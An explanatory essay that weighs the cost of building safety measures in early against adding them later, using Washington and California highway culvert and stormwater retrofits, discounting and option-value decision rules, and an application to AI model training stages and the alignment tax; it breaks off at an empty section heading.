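# Is safety cheaper to build in early or to add later? Evidence from infrastructure and what it implies for AI labs

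## What it means to build safety in early or add it later

Anyone who builds something large and long-lived can deal with the harm it may do or suffer either while building it or once it is in use. Highway agencies face this choice over traffic noise and blocked streams, and building owners face it over earthquakes. Companies that train large AI models face it when they decide how much to spend on making a model behave as intended, and at which stage of development to spend it.

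For example, an engineer who knows before a road is built that salmon swim up a stream in its path can design a wider culvert, the pipe that carries the stream under the road. A crew then sets the culvert in an open trench and builds the road on top. The Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT) has guidance for designing such crossings and expects new highways that follow it to add no further barriers to fish, according to the agency's *Environment* page.

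Most of Washington's culverts are older than that guidance. Crews laid them decades before anyone fully understood what fish need, according to WSDOT's *Fish Passage Program Cost Management Recommendations* (2024). Since 2013, a federal court order has required the state to open the blocked streams, so WSDOT now replaces culverts under working highways, which costs billions of dollars. Watts's *Washington Removes Barriers, Improves Fish Passage* (2016) describes one site where crews dug out the fill down to the streambed while traffic detoured onto nearby roads. Where a highway has to stay open, contractors build temporary lanes and bridges and later remove them. The state's wildlife department allows work in the stream only during a set season, sometimes just a few weeks long, and a job that overruns it may have to wait for the next year's season.

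A mitigation is a measure that reduces the harm a structure or system does or suffers, such as a noise wall, a fish-passable culvert or protection for a bridge pier. If the measure belongs to the original design and the builder pays for it during first construction or training, it is a designed-in measure. If someone adds it after the structure or system is in use, it is a retrofit. The retrofit multiple compares the two prices:

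*retrofit multiple = cost of adding the measure later ÷ extra cost of including it at the start*

The multiple compares the cost of adding a measure later with the extra cost of including it at the start. In an invented example, a plain culvert costs $200,000, a fish-passable one costs $300,000, and replacing the plain one later costs $1 million. The extra cost at the start is $100,000, so the multiple is 10. Dividing by the full price of the better culvert would give 3.3, but that price includes the $200,000 that the plain culvert would cost anyway. The extra cost can be hard to observe because nobody builds the same crossing both with and without the measure. A high multiple is also not enough to decide when to pay, because a bill due in forty years, or never, counts for less than one due today.

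The cost of adding a measure later depends a lot on whether it is part of the main structure. A crew can add a noise wall beside a road without rebuilding anything, so the wall is a separable measure. A culvert is an embedded measure, because changing it means opening or replacing the road above. A large part of the cost of retrofitting an embedded measure is for access, including digging, detours and restoring the pavement.

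That access is sometimes free or nearly free. Every structure has a replacement cycle, the time until its owner would rebuild or replace it anyway. Under the court order in Washington, a culvert that blocks less than 200 meters of upstream habitat can wait until the end of its useful life or until another project reaches the site, while most of the larger barriers have a 2030 deadline. When the old pipe has to come out anyway, providing for fish adds only the difference in cost between a plain new culvert and a better one. A retrofit that waits for the end of the cycle therefore costs about as much as a measure designed into the next structure.

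### How developers make a large AI model

Developers build large language models, the AI systems behind current chatbots and coding agents, in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code along with its models. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

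The team first prepared the data by gathering web pages, scientific papers and other text, removing duplicates, and choosing a mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the first and most expensive training stage, the model learned to predict this text token by token. This took about 44 days, most of them on 1,024 specialized chips. Midtraining continued the training on 100 billion tokens from documents selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. It took about a day and a half, and training on long documents took another day. Post-training, which took about nine days, turned the model into an assistant. The model imitated worked examples, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and then went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried tasks and training strengthened whatever earned a good score. Deployment follows, when the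 developer makes the model available to users.

The whole sequence took about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at market rates for the chips. But the 56 days understate the computing done in the later stages, because generating data for post-training took another 4.9 million chip-hours on a government supercomputer with a different type of chip, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

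The boundaries between stages are also less clear than the list suggests. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition, and defines it as any phase between pretraining and posttraining that uses less data than pretraining, and more specialized data. Ettinger and colleagues count the days they spent on midtraining as pretraining.

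A lab can pay for safety at every one of these points.

| Stage | What the developer does | What safety money can buy there |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Collects, cleans and selects text | Filters that remove dangerous material |
| Pretraining | Trains the model to predict the text | Labels or weights that steer what it learns from each document; tests of unfinished versions |
| Midtraining | Continues training on selected documents | Documents that describe or show the intended behavior |
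| Post-training | Trains an assistant or agent | Examples of safe answers, human feedback, reinforcement learning on safety tasks |
| Deployment | Runs the model for users | Standing instructions, screening of requests and answers, monitoring, limits on access |

Variants of a model share the early stages of training and split at the later ones. The Olmo team, for example, trained one base model and then developed it into two variants, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. Anything the team does before the split carries over to both variants, but it has to repeat any later measure for each one.

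Safety measures applied at deployment can be fully separable from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical parameters. Fable, for the general public, has additional safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, for vetted users, has looser safeguards. Filtering the pretraining data is at the other extreme, because it affects the whole model, and fully undoing or redoing it would mean training again.

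Safety training done after pretraining but before release is designed in by the definitions above, because the lab pays for it during the model's first training. Only a change to a model already in use is a retrofit. People who work on AI often describe post-training as something added afterwards, which is true relative to pretraining. For AI, then, "early" and "late" are unclear unless the stages are also named.

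### Alignment cost

Alignment cost is the extra money, time, computation or lost capability needed to make an AI system behave as intended. Researchers usually call it the alignment tax or safety tax. The earliest use of "alignment tax" that Wiktionary lists is from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also writes on AI risk, and described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment."

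Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to pay it, either by persuading them individually or, as the EA Forum's entry on the subject adds, by helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax through technical work, so that less persuasion is necessary. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where aligning a system destroys all its usefulness. Timing belongs mostly with Christiano's second approach, because if the same protection costs less at a different stage, moving it there reduces the tax without changing anyone's willingness to pay.

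Aligning a model can take extra development effort, delay its deployment, and reduce its performance. Jan Leike, who worked on aligning OpenAI's early language models, separated these three effects in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. They do not convert neatly to dollars.

The financial cost covers researchers, human feedback and computing. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The delay is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one fit to release. OpenAI needed about nine months to do this for GPT-3, and later needed about three, when the team could reuse its code and data.

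Developers can measure the other alignment taxes in computation. If an aligned model does worse at some task, the developer can run it several times and keep the best answer, and the tax is the extra computation. Having to run every task twice is a 100 percent tax. Leike also gives an example in which a tenth of tasks need four runs. He calls this a 40 percent tax, but counting only the three extra runs, as in the first example, gives 30 percent.

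Researchers usually measure lost capability by subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a pretrained model's score on general tests minus its score after safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety* (2026) instead measures how much less useful a model's answers become on harmless requests, where a helpful answer is also a safe one. It notes that some earlier work used "safety tax" only for losses in reasoning. Either figure can be negative, because alignment training sometimes improves a model.

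Both definitions take as their baseline a model that has not yet had safety training, so a comparison of early and late safety measures can miss capabilities lost to the early ones. Suppose a lab filters its pretraining data and the model ends up knowing less chemistry. The "before" score already includes that loss, so subtracting the "after" score does not reveal it. To measure the filter's effect, the lab would have to train a second model on unfiltered data, which few labs can afford to do at full scale.

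Developers can also trade one drawback of safety work for another. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5, it favored classifiers with wide coverage to launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. This reduced the delay but blocked more requests. Proposals for safe AI also differ in how much delay, expense and loss of performance they involve. According to AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, training advanced systems to hold human values would be slow to get working, but fairly inexpensive and with very little loss of performance.

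### Cheaper for whom, and how safe?

People arguing about timing tend to treat three questions as one: which timing costs the payer less, which costs society less, and which gives better protection. The answers can differ for the same safety measure.

The narrowest measure of cost counts only what the payer spends or loses. For a culvert, that is the highway agency's budget, and for a model, it is the lab's spending plus any business it loses. WSDOT wants to use full road closures more often because they shorten the job and save the expense of temporary lanes, but its accounts don't include the time drivers spend on detours. Construction delays drivers even without full closures. Sailor (2024) reported that travelers on the highways between Olympia and Montesano had been slowing through five separate construction zones since spring 2023.

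An accounting for society as a whole includes those drivers and the harm done while there is no mitigation. In Washington, that harm means decades of streams closed to salmon and damage to the tribes' treaty fishing rights. But some of the payer's losses are smaller for society, or aren't losses at all. If a customer leaves a cautious AI lab for a less cautious one, the lab loses the revenue but the customer still gets the service. Leike thought customers could switch so easily that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Users also lose out when a classifier blocks their harmless requests, and most of that loss doesn't appear in the lab's accounts.

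How well a measure protects is a separate question from either account, because the early and late versions are seldom the same. California's highway agency, Caltrans, mainly used partial solutions for fish passage, typically baffles or weirs that control the speed and depth of water inside an existing large culvert (Caltrans 2017). Washington and Oregon concentrated on full-passage designs such as bridges. Comparing the price of baffles with that of a bridge means little without also comparing how many fish get through. A measure in place from the start protects for longer, but it doesn't always protect better, because a later one can draw on what people have learned since. The crossings WSDOT builds today are larger and more resilient than its old ones, whose engineers could not have designed for needs that nobody yet understood.

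People often claim that safety is always cheaper to build in early, which here means that the retrofit multiple exceeds 1 for every mitigation. Evidence that seems to support this claim often concerns a different comparison. For example, WSDOT writes that correcting certain newly found fish barriers now will in many instances save substantial money over time. Some of those culverts are already failing, and others lie in or near projects the agency has to carry out anyway. WSDOT is comparing a retrofit today with a retrofit later, not with the added cost of putting a fish-passable culvert in the original road.

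As worded, the hypothesis is easy to refute, since a single retrofit that cost no more than the designed-in version would be enough. A weaker claim, that building safety in early is usually cheaper for embedded measures but often not for separable ones, would be more useful to someone with a budget. It is also harder to test, because each case requires the early and late costs, a record of who paid, and some evidence of how well each version worked.

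## How to compare paying now with paying later

A builder who has those figures still needs a way to combine them, because it would pay the early cost for certain but might never face the later one. Suppose a highway agency can include a mitigation in a new road for an extra cost, C. If it leaves the mitigation out and needs it later, the retrofit costs kC, where k is the retrofit multiple. Let p be the agency's estimate of the chance that the mitigation will prove necessary. Let q be the chance that an early version is the right one, since builders know less at the start.

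The retrofit would take place T years from now and cost kC. At a discount rate of r a year, the agency can cover that cost by setting aside kC/(1+r)^T today. Until the retrofit, the road causes harm that the measure would have prevented, and H is the present value of that harm.

If the agency waits, it pays only if the need arises:

*expected cost of waiting = p × (kC/(1+r)^T + H)*

If it builds the measure in, it pays C whatever happens. There is also a chance, p × (1 − q), that it needs the measure and has the wrong version. It then pays for the retrofit anyway and the harm occurs as before:

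*expected cost of building in = C + p × (1 − q) × (kC/(1+r)^T + H)*

Subtracting one from the other gives the decision rule:

*build in when C < p × q × (kC/(1+r)^T + H)*

The right-hand side is the expected saving. It contains both p and q because an early measure saves money only if the agency turns out to need it and has chosen the right design.

For simplicity, the rule treats a wrong early version as worthless, though in practice such a version might give partial protection, or might get in the way and make the retrofit more expensive. The rule also assumes that by year T the agency knows whether it needs the measure and which version to install.

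If there is no harm before the retrofit (H = 0), C drops out and the rule is to build in when the multiple k exceeds (1+r)^T/(p × q). At a discount rate of 5 percent and a wait of 20 years, k must exceed about 2.65 even if the need and the design are both certain. If the chance of needing the measure is 0.5 and the chance of choosing the right version is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 6.6. The table gives the threshold for other waits and discount rates.

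| Chances of need (p) and right design (q) | Years until retrofit | Threshold at 2% | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, q = 1 | 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| p = 1, q = 1 | 20 | 1.5 | 2.65 | 3.9 |
| p = 1, q = 1 | 40 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.8 | 20 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.8 | 40 | 5.5 | 17.6 | 37.4 |

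A retrofit multiple above 1 does not by itself justify building safety in early. If waiting causes no harm, a multiple just above 1 is enough only when the need is certain, the design is right and the retrofit would follow at once. An AI lab faces a wait closer to half a year, which makes discounting almost irrelevant. The multiple must still exceed about 2.6, because the lab may be paying for a safeguard that it doesn't need or that doesn't work.

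Harm before the retrofit lowers the threshold, sometimes by a lot. In the invented culvert example from earlier, suppose building in fish passage adds $100,000 at the start and a retrofit costs $1 million. With the same 0.5 and 0.8 chances and a 5 percent rate, a retrofit due in 20 years gives an expected saving of about $151,000. That is more than the $100,000 extra cost, so the agency should build in. If the retrofit is 40 years away, the saving falls to about $57,000 and the agency should wait, even though the retrofit costs 10 times as much. But this assumes the blocked stream does no harm for 40 years. If the lost fish are worth more than about $6,300 a year, the agency should still build in.

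Building in can be worthwhile even when a retrofit costs no more than the original measure would have, if enough harm occurs before the retrofit. For a multiple of 1, a half-year wait and the same chances, the agency should build in if the harm during those six months exceeds about 1.5 times C.

### Discount rates and changing prices

The discount rate represents what the money could have earned or done elsewhere, which *Engineering Economic Analysis Practices for Highway Investment* (National Academies, 2012) calls the opportunity cost of capital. The rate should exclude general inflation, and the early and late costs should be in dollars of the same year. Comparing a 1990 construction bill with a 2020 retrofit bill without adjusting for inflation overstates the ratio of the late cost to the early one.

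Official discount rates differ enough to change whether paying now or paying later looks cheaper. The White House budget office (OMB, 2026) gives a 20-year rate of 2.0 percent, excluding inflation, for cost-effectiveness comparisons, but says its rates do not apply to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. For such analysis, the US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) tells applicants for highway and freight grants to use 7 percent. The department changed its rates after OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked the 2023 guidance on discounting and restored the 1992 version.

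The right discount rate for choosing between early and late mitigation isn't obvious. If both versions protect equally well and differ only in cost, the choice looks like a cost-effectiveness comparison. If the analysis also puts a dollar value on the harm from delay, it looks more like benefit-cost analysis. In the 20-year case with uncertain need and design, a multiple of 6 would justify building in at 2 percent but fall well short at 7 percent. Federal practice elsewhere is to show results at more than one rate. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, guidance on counting the costs of regulations, notes that cost-benefit analyses of major rules must use both 3 and 7 percent.

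Uncertainty about the discount rate favors acting early when the wait is very long. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that $100 due in 50 years is worth about $37 today at 2 percent and $14 at 4 percent. If each rate is equally likely, the average is about $26, which corresponds to a single rate of just under 2.8 percent. The lower rate counts for more in the average, and this effect grows with the wait.

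The price of a particular kind of work can also rise faster or slower than inflation. Suppose k uses today's retrofit price, but that price falls by 3 percent a year after inflation as contractors find better methods. In the 20-year case at 5 percent, the threshold rises from 6.6 to about 12.2. If retrofit prices instead rise by 2 percent a year after inflation, perhaps because the land around the road is built up, the threshold falls to about 4.5. Such forecasts are hard to make. Pindyck notes that we know the current cost of scrubbers, which remove sulfur from power-plant exhaust, but not their future cost.

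### Make-ready provisions

The agency can also spend a small amount early to make a later retrofit cheaper, without installing the full measure. Examples of such a make-ready provision include buying a wider strip of land or pouring a foundation strong enough for a future wall. The provision is better than waiting when it costs less than the chance of using it times the discounted saving on the retrofit.

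Suppose the agency can spend $20,000 now to prepare the culvert site, which would cut the cost of a later retrofit from $1 million to $600,000. With a 20-year wait and the same chances as before, waiting without preparing the site has an expected cost of about $188,000. Installing the full measure now has an expected cost of about $138,000, including the chance of having to redo it. The make-ready provision has an expected cost of about $133,000 if it suits whatever design the agency eventually chooses. But if the provision has the same 20 percent chance of being wrong as the full measure, its expected cost rises to about $148,000, making the full measure cheaper. A make-ready provision is therefore most useful when it works with many possible designs.

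Washington's highway agency rejected something close to a make-ready provision on State Route 522. Its plan to widen about four miles of the road included shoulders as deep as the main lanes, so that they could carry traffic later, for example during construction. According to the National Academies, the extra depth would have cost $1.2 million. Reviewers judged that the shoulders would probably not have to carry main-lane traffic in the foreseeable future, and the agency switched to shallower ones. The agency did not publish a probability, but the decision rule gives a rough break-even value. If strengthening the shoulders in 20 years would have cost $6 million (an invented figure), the full depth would have paid off at a 5 percent discount rate only if the chance of needing it exceeded about 53 percent.

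Planners also have to choose how large to build the first version. *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi, 1988) found that irreversibility generally favors starting smaller than a planner who ignored the future would. However, fixed costs for adding more later can favor a larger start. Much of the cost of retrofitting an embedded measure such as a culvert is fixed, because the crew has to dig up the road however much wider the new pipe is.

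### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the general case for waiting in the 1970s, while studying decisions to develop wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a tract that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and by the second period the owner knows more about what each use is worth. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest form of the model, in which developing now fixes the land's use in both periods, while preserving it lets the owner choose again with the new information.

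Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. In this model it is:

*option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])*

Here "preserve" and "develop" stand for the second-period benefits of each use, and E means the average over possible outcomes. An owner who waits can pick the better use in each case, so their second-period benefits are never lower than if they had chosen one use for every case based on averages. For example, suppose that in the second period developed land is worth 100, and preserved land is worth either 180 or nothing, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 90 on average, so a planner using averages would develop and get 100. An owner who waits gets 180 half the time and develops for 100 the other half, for an average of 140. The option value is 140 minus 100, or 40, and the owner should develop now only if an extra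 period of development brings in more than that.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result independently, using the example of a ring highway that would destroy public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't dislike risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that this holds more widely than economists had recognized. It can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

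A similar idea developed in finance, where an option is the right to buy something later at a set price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10 percent discount rate, building now is worth $300 on average after the factory's cost. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so being able to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the loss that waiting might avoid.

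Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this approach in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Fisher showed that its basic model is formally equivalent to the earlier one about land, although the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* cites later work that treats the two kinds of option value as distinct but related. Both kinds exist only if decision-makers can learn something useful while they wait.

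The decision rule for mitigation already includes a simple option value, the benefit of being able to skip an unnecessary retrofit. If the agency had to commit today to a retrofit in 20 years, whether or not it turned out to be necessary, it would build the mitigation in now once k exceeded 2.65. If it can skip an unnecessary retrofit, and the chance of needing one is 0.5, k has to exceed 5.3. Adding a separate allowance for option value would count the same benefit twice. However, the rule leaves out some flexibility because it fixes the retrofit date. An agency that can reconsider every year may find a better time, such as when it has to repave the road anyway.

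Acting early can sometimes be the more cautious choice. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, distinguishes two kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on preventing pollution usually can't be recovered, which favors waiting, but the damage from pollution can be permanent, which favors acting early.

In his numerical model, a policy costs $2 billion and ends the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it remains in the environment, and in ten years society will learn whether the figure is really $10 or $30. By a standard calculation, adopting the policy now yields a net gain of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and then acting only if the damage is high yields $87 million more. That result assumes that 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1 percent does, acting now is better than waiting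 by $162 million.

In the same model, more uncertainty favors waiting. Pindyck widened the possible damage to $0 or $40 a ton while keeping the average at $20. Waiting was then better than acting now by $506 million in the 2 percent case, and it was still better in the 1 percent case. The worse bad outcome doesn't change the comparison because, with the average held fixed, only the good outcome determines how much regret waiting can avoid. This seems to conflict with the common view that uncertainty is a reason for precaution, but the model has no catastrophic threshold. In a 2006 paper, Pindyck argues that an unknown tipping point, beyond which damage becomes severe, can favor earlier and stronger action.

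Money spent early on a culvert is hard to recover once the pipe is under the road. The harm from delay may be just as hard to undo if a salmon run dies out before the retrofit, since opening the stream afterwards would not bring those fish back. H therefore has to include any harm from the delay that continues after year T. Leaving it out would bias the rule toward waiting in the cases where waiting is most dangerous.

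The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Arrow and Fisher's model assumes that it arrives whether or not anyone builds, as Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) explains. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the opposite case, where only an irreversible commitment produces new information. The advantage of waiting can then disappear. An agency that never builds a fish-passable culvert will learn little about which designs work, so it may do better to install a few early, even if the rule favors waiting at each site considered alone.

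Few studies estimate how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes one study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation. This effect mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. If that is typical, an agency would gain more from better estimates of C, k and H than from a more elaborate model of waiting.

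### Checks on a cost comparison

Estimating k usually means comparing published costs from different projects, and several things other than timing can make those costs differ.

The two versions have to give the same level of protection, which the baffles and bridges mentioned earlier did not. The analyst can either limit the comparison to designs that meet the same standard or add the cost of bringing the weaker one up to it. The protection also has to last equally long. The National Academies recommend an analysis period long enough to cover equivalent performance, including later maintenance and rehabilitation.

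The sites should be equally difficult as well. New highways often cross open land, while many retrofits take place in built-up areas with buried pipes and little room for equipment, so the ratio of average retrofit cost to average new-construction cost reflects location as well as timing. The ratio can also understate the added cost of retrofitting if an agency retrofits its easiest sites first. The best comparison is between two estimates for the same site, even though one has to be hypothetical.

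Pilot prices are another source of error, because the first few installations of a new measure often include design work, monitoring and mistakes that later ones avoid. Comparing a pilot retrofit with a routine designed-in measure makes k too high, and the reverse makes it too low. The same problem arises with AI, since OpenAI's first effort to make a pretrained model fit for release took much longer than its later work.

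A comparison from society's point of view also has to count the disruption to users. The National Academies describe a road-widening project on Washington's State Route 24, where engineers compared concrete with asphalt over 50 years. Asphalt cost the agency about $530,000 less but needed more frequent repairs, which cost drivers about $513,000 more. The totals were within 1 percent of each other, and the engineers chose concrete. Managers then noticed that nobody had considered working at night, which reduced the cost to drivers to $35,000 for asphalt and $12,000 for concrete. That made asphalt about a third cheaper overall, so the agency switched to it. A retrofit multiple that includes drivers' time can depend just as heavily on when crews work.

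Finally, a benefit-cost ratio differs from a retrofit multiple because it divides a project's benefits by its own costs. In an invented USDOT example, a $50 million project improves two miles of railway track and separates the railway from a road at a crossing where seven people died in ten years. Discounted at 7 percent, ten years of benefits come to about $57 million and the cost to about $41 million, a ratio of 1.4. The project is worth doing, but the ratio doesn't show whether the separation would have cost less when the railway was new. It also doesn't show whether waiting another five years would be better, because USDOT tells applicants not to assume in their baseline that the same improvement will happen later. A retrofit that prevents a lot of harm can have a high benefit-cost ratio even if building it in would have cost almost as much, which would make its multiple close to 1.

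## Adding stormwater treatment and fish passage to existing highways

Much of the evidence on the cost of highway retrofits exists because of lawsuits. They forced California's highway agency to try cleaning the water that runs off its freeways, and Washington's highway agency to replace culverts that block salmon. Both agencies published what they spent on these changes to roads already in use.

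### Runoff from California's freeways

Rain washes sediment, metals and other pollutants off a road and into nearby streams. An agency can reduce this pollution by holding the water in a basin while the sediment settles, running it through sand or grass, or letting it soak into the ground. Engineers call these methods best management practices, or BMPs.

Caltrans, California's transportation agency, installed about three dozen stormwater treatment devices at existing sites around Los Angeles and San Diego after litigation with environmental groups and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Caltrans' *BMP Retrofit Pilot Program* (2004) describes the results. The devices included inserts that fit inside an existing drain, sand filters, grass channels called swales, and large basins. Representatives of both sides in the lawsuit oversaw the work.

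Caltrans kept detailed accounts of its construction costs, and independent reviewers checked them. The costs were as much as ten times the prices in a nationwide survey, or more, according to the National Academies' *Guidelines for Evaluating and Selecting Modifications to Existing Roadway Drainage Infrastructure* (2012).

At many sites, much of the money went to altering the old storm drains so that enough water reached the new device. Crews also kept finding buried pipes and unsuitable soil, even where they had drawings of what was underground. Buried objects and utility conflicts accounted for 4.3 percent of construction costs, and traffic control, safety and security for about 7.5 percent. Removing both would reduce a tenfold cost difference only to about 8.8 times.

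Some of the rest came from running a pilot. Caltrans warned that certain costs were specific to the trial and that it had not used standard competitive bidding, so a large program might pay less. The team was also still learning, as mosquitoes bred wherever water stood for at least 72 hours and many of the devices had to be modified during the study. But a large program might also pay more, because Caltrans chose the sites it considered most suitable and bought no land, which could cost $500,000 to $2 million an acre in dense urban areas.

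Schueler and colleagues (2007) at the Center for Watershed Protection, whose results the National Academies summarize, provide better evidence on the retrofit multiple. Across nearly 100 projects around the country, building a retrofit generally cost 1.5 to 6 times as much as building the equivalent device new. This ratio is close to a retrofit multiple because a basin is a separable measure, so building a road without one saves the basin's full cost. The ratio still includes the effect of any differences between the retrofit sites and the new ones.

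The two sets of retrofits also had very different costs. The table gives the construction cost, in 2009 dollars, per cubic meter of runoff a device can treat.

| Retrofitted device | Caltrans (average) | Schueler and colleagues (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Detention basin or pond | $760 | $113 |
| Grass swale | $968 | $470 |
| Sand filter | $1,863 | $752 |

Caltrans paid roughly two to seven times as much as the others in this table, and timing can't explain the difference because all the projects are retrofits. Difficult freeway sites, small devices and pilot conditions probably explain most of it. If they account for a factor of two to seven in a tenfold difference from new construction, timing accounts for a factor of about 1.5 to 5, which is close to Schueler's range. The agreement is loose, because the table compares averages with medians and the projects followed different design standards.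 But it suggests that "ten times or more" is a poor estimate of how much acting late raised Caltrans's costs.

Schueler's range covers only construction costs. Designers usually budget more for unexpected costs on a retrofit than on new work, which raises the multiple a little. Including maintenance lowers it, because the owner has to clean out a basin regardless of when it was built. For Caltrans' detention basins, 20 years of maintenance added $107 to the $760 in the table.

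Even so, Schueler's range of multiples, 1.5 to 6, isn't enough to decide when to build. If a need is certain to arise in 20 years and the discount rate is 5 percent, the decision rule's threshold is about 2.65, which falls within that range. For many devices, when to build therefore depends on how much damage the untreated runoff does.

Some devices cost about the same whether they are installed during construction or added later. The National Academies exclude drain inserts from their finding that retrofits cost much more than new construction, since a worker can fit one into an existing inlet. Caltrans noticed that its test swales and grass strips closely resembled the ordinary planted shoulders along many California highways. Those shoulders might already clean runoff about as well, although nobody had designed them to, and Caltrans called for more research.

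### Combining a retrofit with other roadwork

According to the National Academies, retrofitting drainage on major projects is most expensive when it is done as a separate job. If the agency is already rebuilding the road, the same crew and equipment can do both jobs behind the same traffic barriers, and one permit can cover both. Designers also have more choice of stormwater device, where to put it and how to connect it to the drains.

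Retrofitting during reconstruction may save the most on storm drains. Sharing all the traffic control and safety measures would have saved Caltrans at most 7.5 percent. Altering the storm drains was a significant part of the cost at many sites, and an agency may already be replacing those drains during reconstruction. Caltrans therefore concluded that planners should consider retrofits in the early stages of a reconstruction project.

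These savings are real only if the other work would have happened anyway. An agency that brings a repaving job forward by ten years to make room for a basin has to count the cost of repaving early. If it waits for the scheduled repaving instead, the road continues to pollute the stream until then.

### How much more a fish-passable culvert costs

Culverts depend much more on the replacement cycle because they are built into the road. The comparison below uses stream simulation. A traditional designer picks the smallest pipe that can carry a chosen flood. In stream simulation, the designer first plans a natural streambed, at least as wide as the stream when it fills its banks, and then fits a culvert or bridge around it. Fish should then be able to swim through the crossing as easily as through the rest of the stream.

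In a national forest in Wisconsin, US Forest Service staff replaced 17 traditional crossings with stream-simulation designs between 2001 and 2015. The agency's *Improving flood resilience using stream simulation crossings* estimates that, at 2020 construction prices, the new culverts cost 21 percent more on average than traditional ones. Minnesota researchers redesigned 12 existing crossings on paper, and the state Local Road Research Board's *Cost Analysis of Fish-Friendly Culvert Designs* reports an average cost increase of 10 percent. Their method comes close to the ideal comparison, which is two estimates for the same site.

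We can calculate a retrofit multiple from the two studies' figures, though neither study measured one. Suppose a traditional culvert costs 100. In Wisconsin, including fish passage at the start adds 21. Adding it later means removing the old pipe and installing a new culvert, which costs at least 121. The multiple is therefore at least 121 ÷ 21, or about 5.8. With Minnesota's 10 percent, it is at least 110 ÷ 10, or 11.

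In general, if the better design adds a fraction *s* to the price, then:

*retrofit multiple ≥ (1 + s) ÷ s = 1 + 1/s*

The multiple is high here because the early version was cheap. Minnesota's multiple is nearly double Wisconsin's, even though its retrofit cost less (110 compared with 121). A high multiple shows that the owner could have paid much less by building early, but it doesn't show that the retrofit is expensive compared with other roadwork.

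The result is very different for larger crossings, where the multiple is only about 1.2 to 1.3. The Forest Service describes bridge-type structures in Wisconsin as "nearly five times (479 percent) more expensive" than traditional culverts. If a culvert costs 100, this could mean that the bridge costs 479 in total, so the extra cost at the start is 379 and the multiple is 479 ÷ 379, or about 1.26. It could also mean that the bridge costs 479 more than the culvert, which gives 579 ÷ 479, or about 1.21. "Nearly five times" fits the first reading better, while the 21 percent for culverts is an increase, which favors the second. The multiple is low on both readings because most of the cost is the bridge itself, which the owner has to pay for whether it is built at the start or later.

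| Crossing (traditional culvert = 100) | Extra cost at the start | Cost of full replacement later | Minimum multiple | Multiple at normal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota culvert | 10 | 110 | 11 | 1 |
| Wisconsin culvert | 21 | 121 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Wisconsin bridge, 479 as total | 379 | 479 | 1.26 | 1 |
| Wisconsin bridge, 479 as increase | 479 | 579 | 1.21 | 1 |

These multiples are minimums because they leave out the extra cost of access under a road in use. If access adds another 100, the Wisconsin culvert's multiple rises from 5.8 to about 10.5, while the multiple for the bridge with a total price of 479 rises only from 1.26 to about 1.5.

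The last column applies if the owner waits until the old pipe wears out, when fish passage again adds only 10 or 21 to the cost of a culvert. Waiting for part of the replacement cycle also lowers the multiple. If the Wisconsin culvert has ten years left, replacing it today costs 121 but avoids spending 100 in ten years, which is worth about 61 today at a 5 percent discount rate. The net cost is about 60, for a multiple of 2.8. With five years left, the multiple is about 2. Later replacements also move earlier, but this changes the figures very little. For bridges, the multiple was already small, except for access.

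### Is the extra cost really that small?

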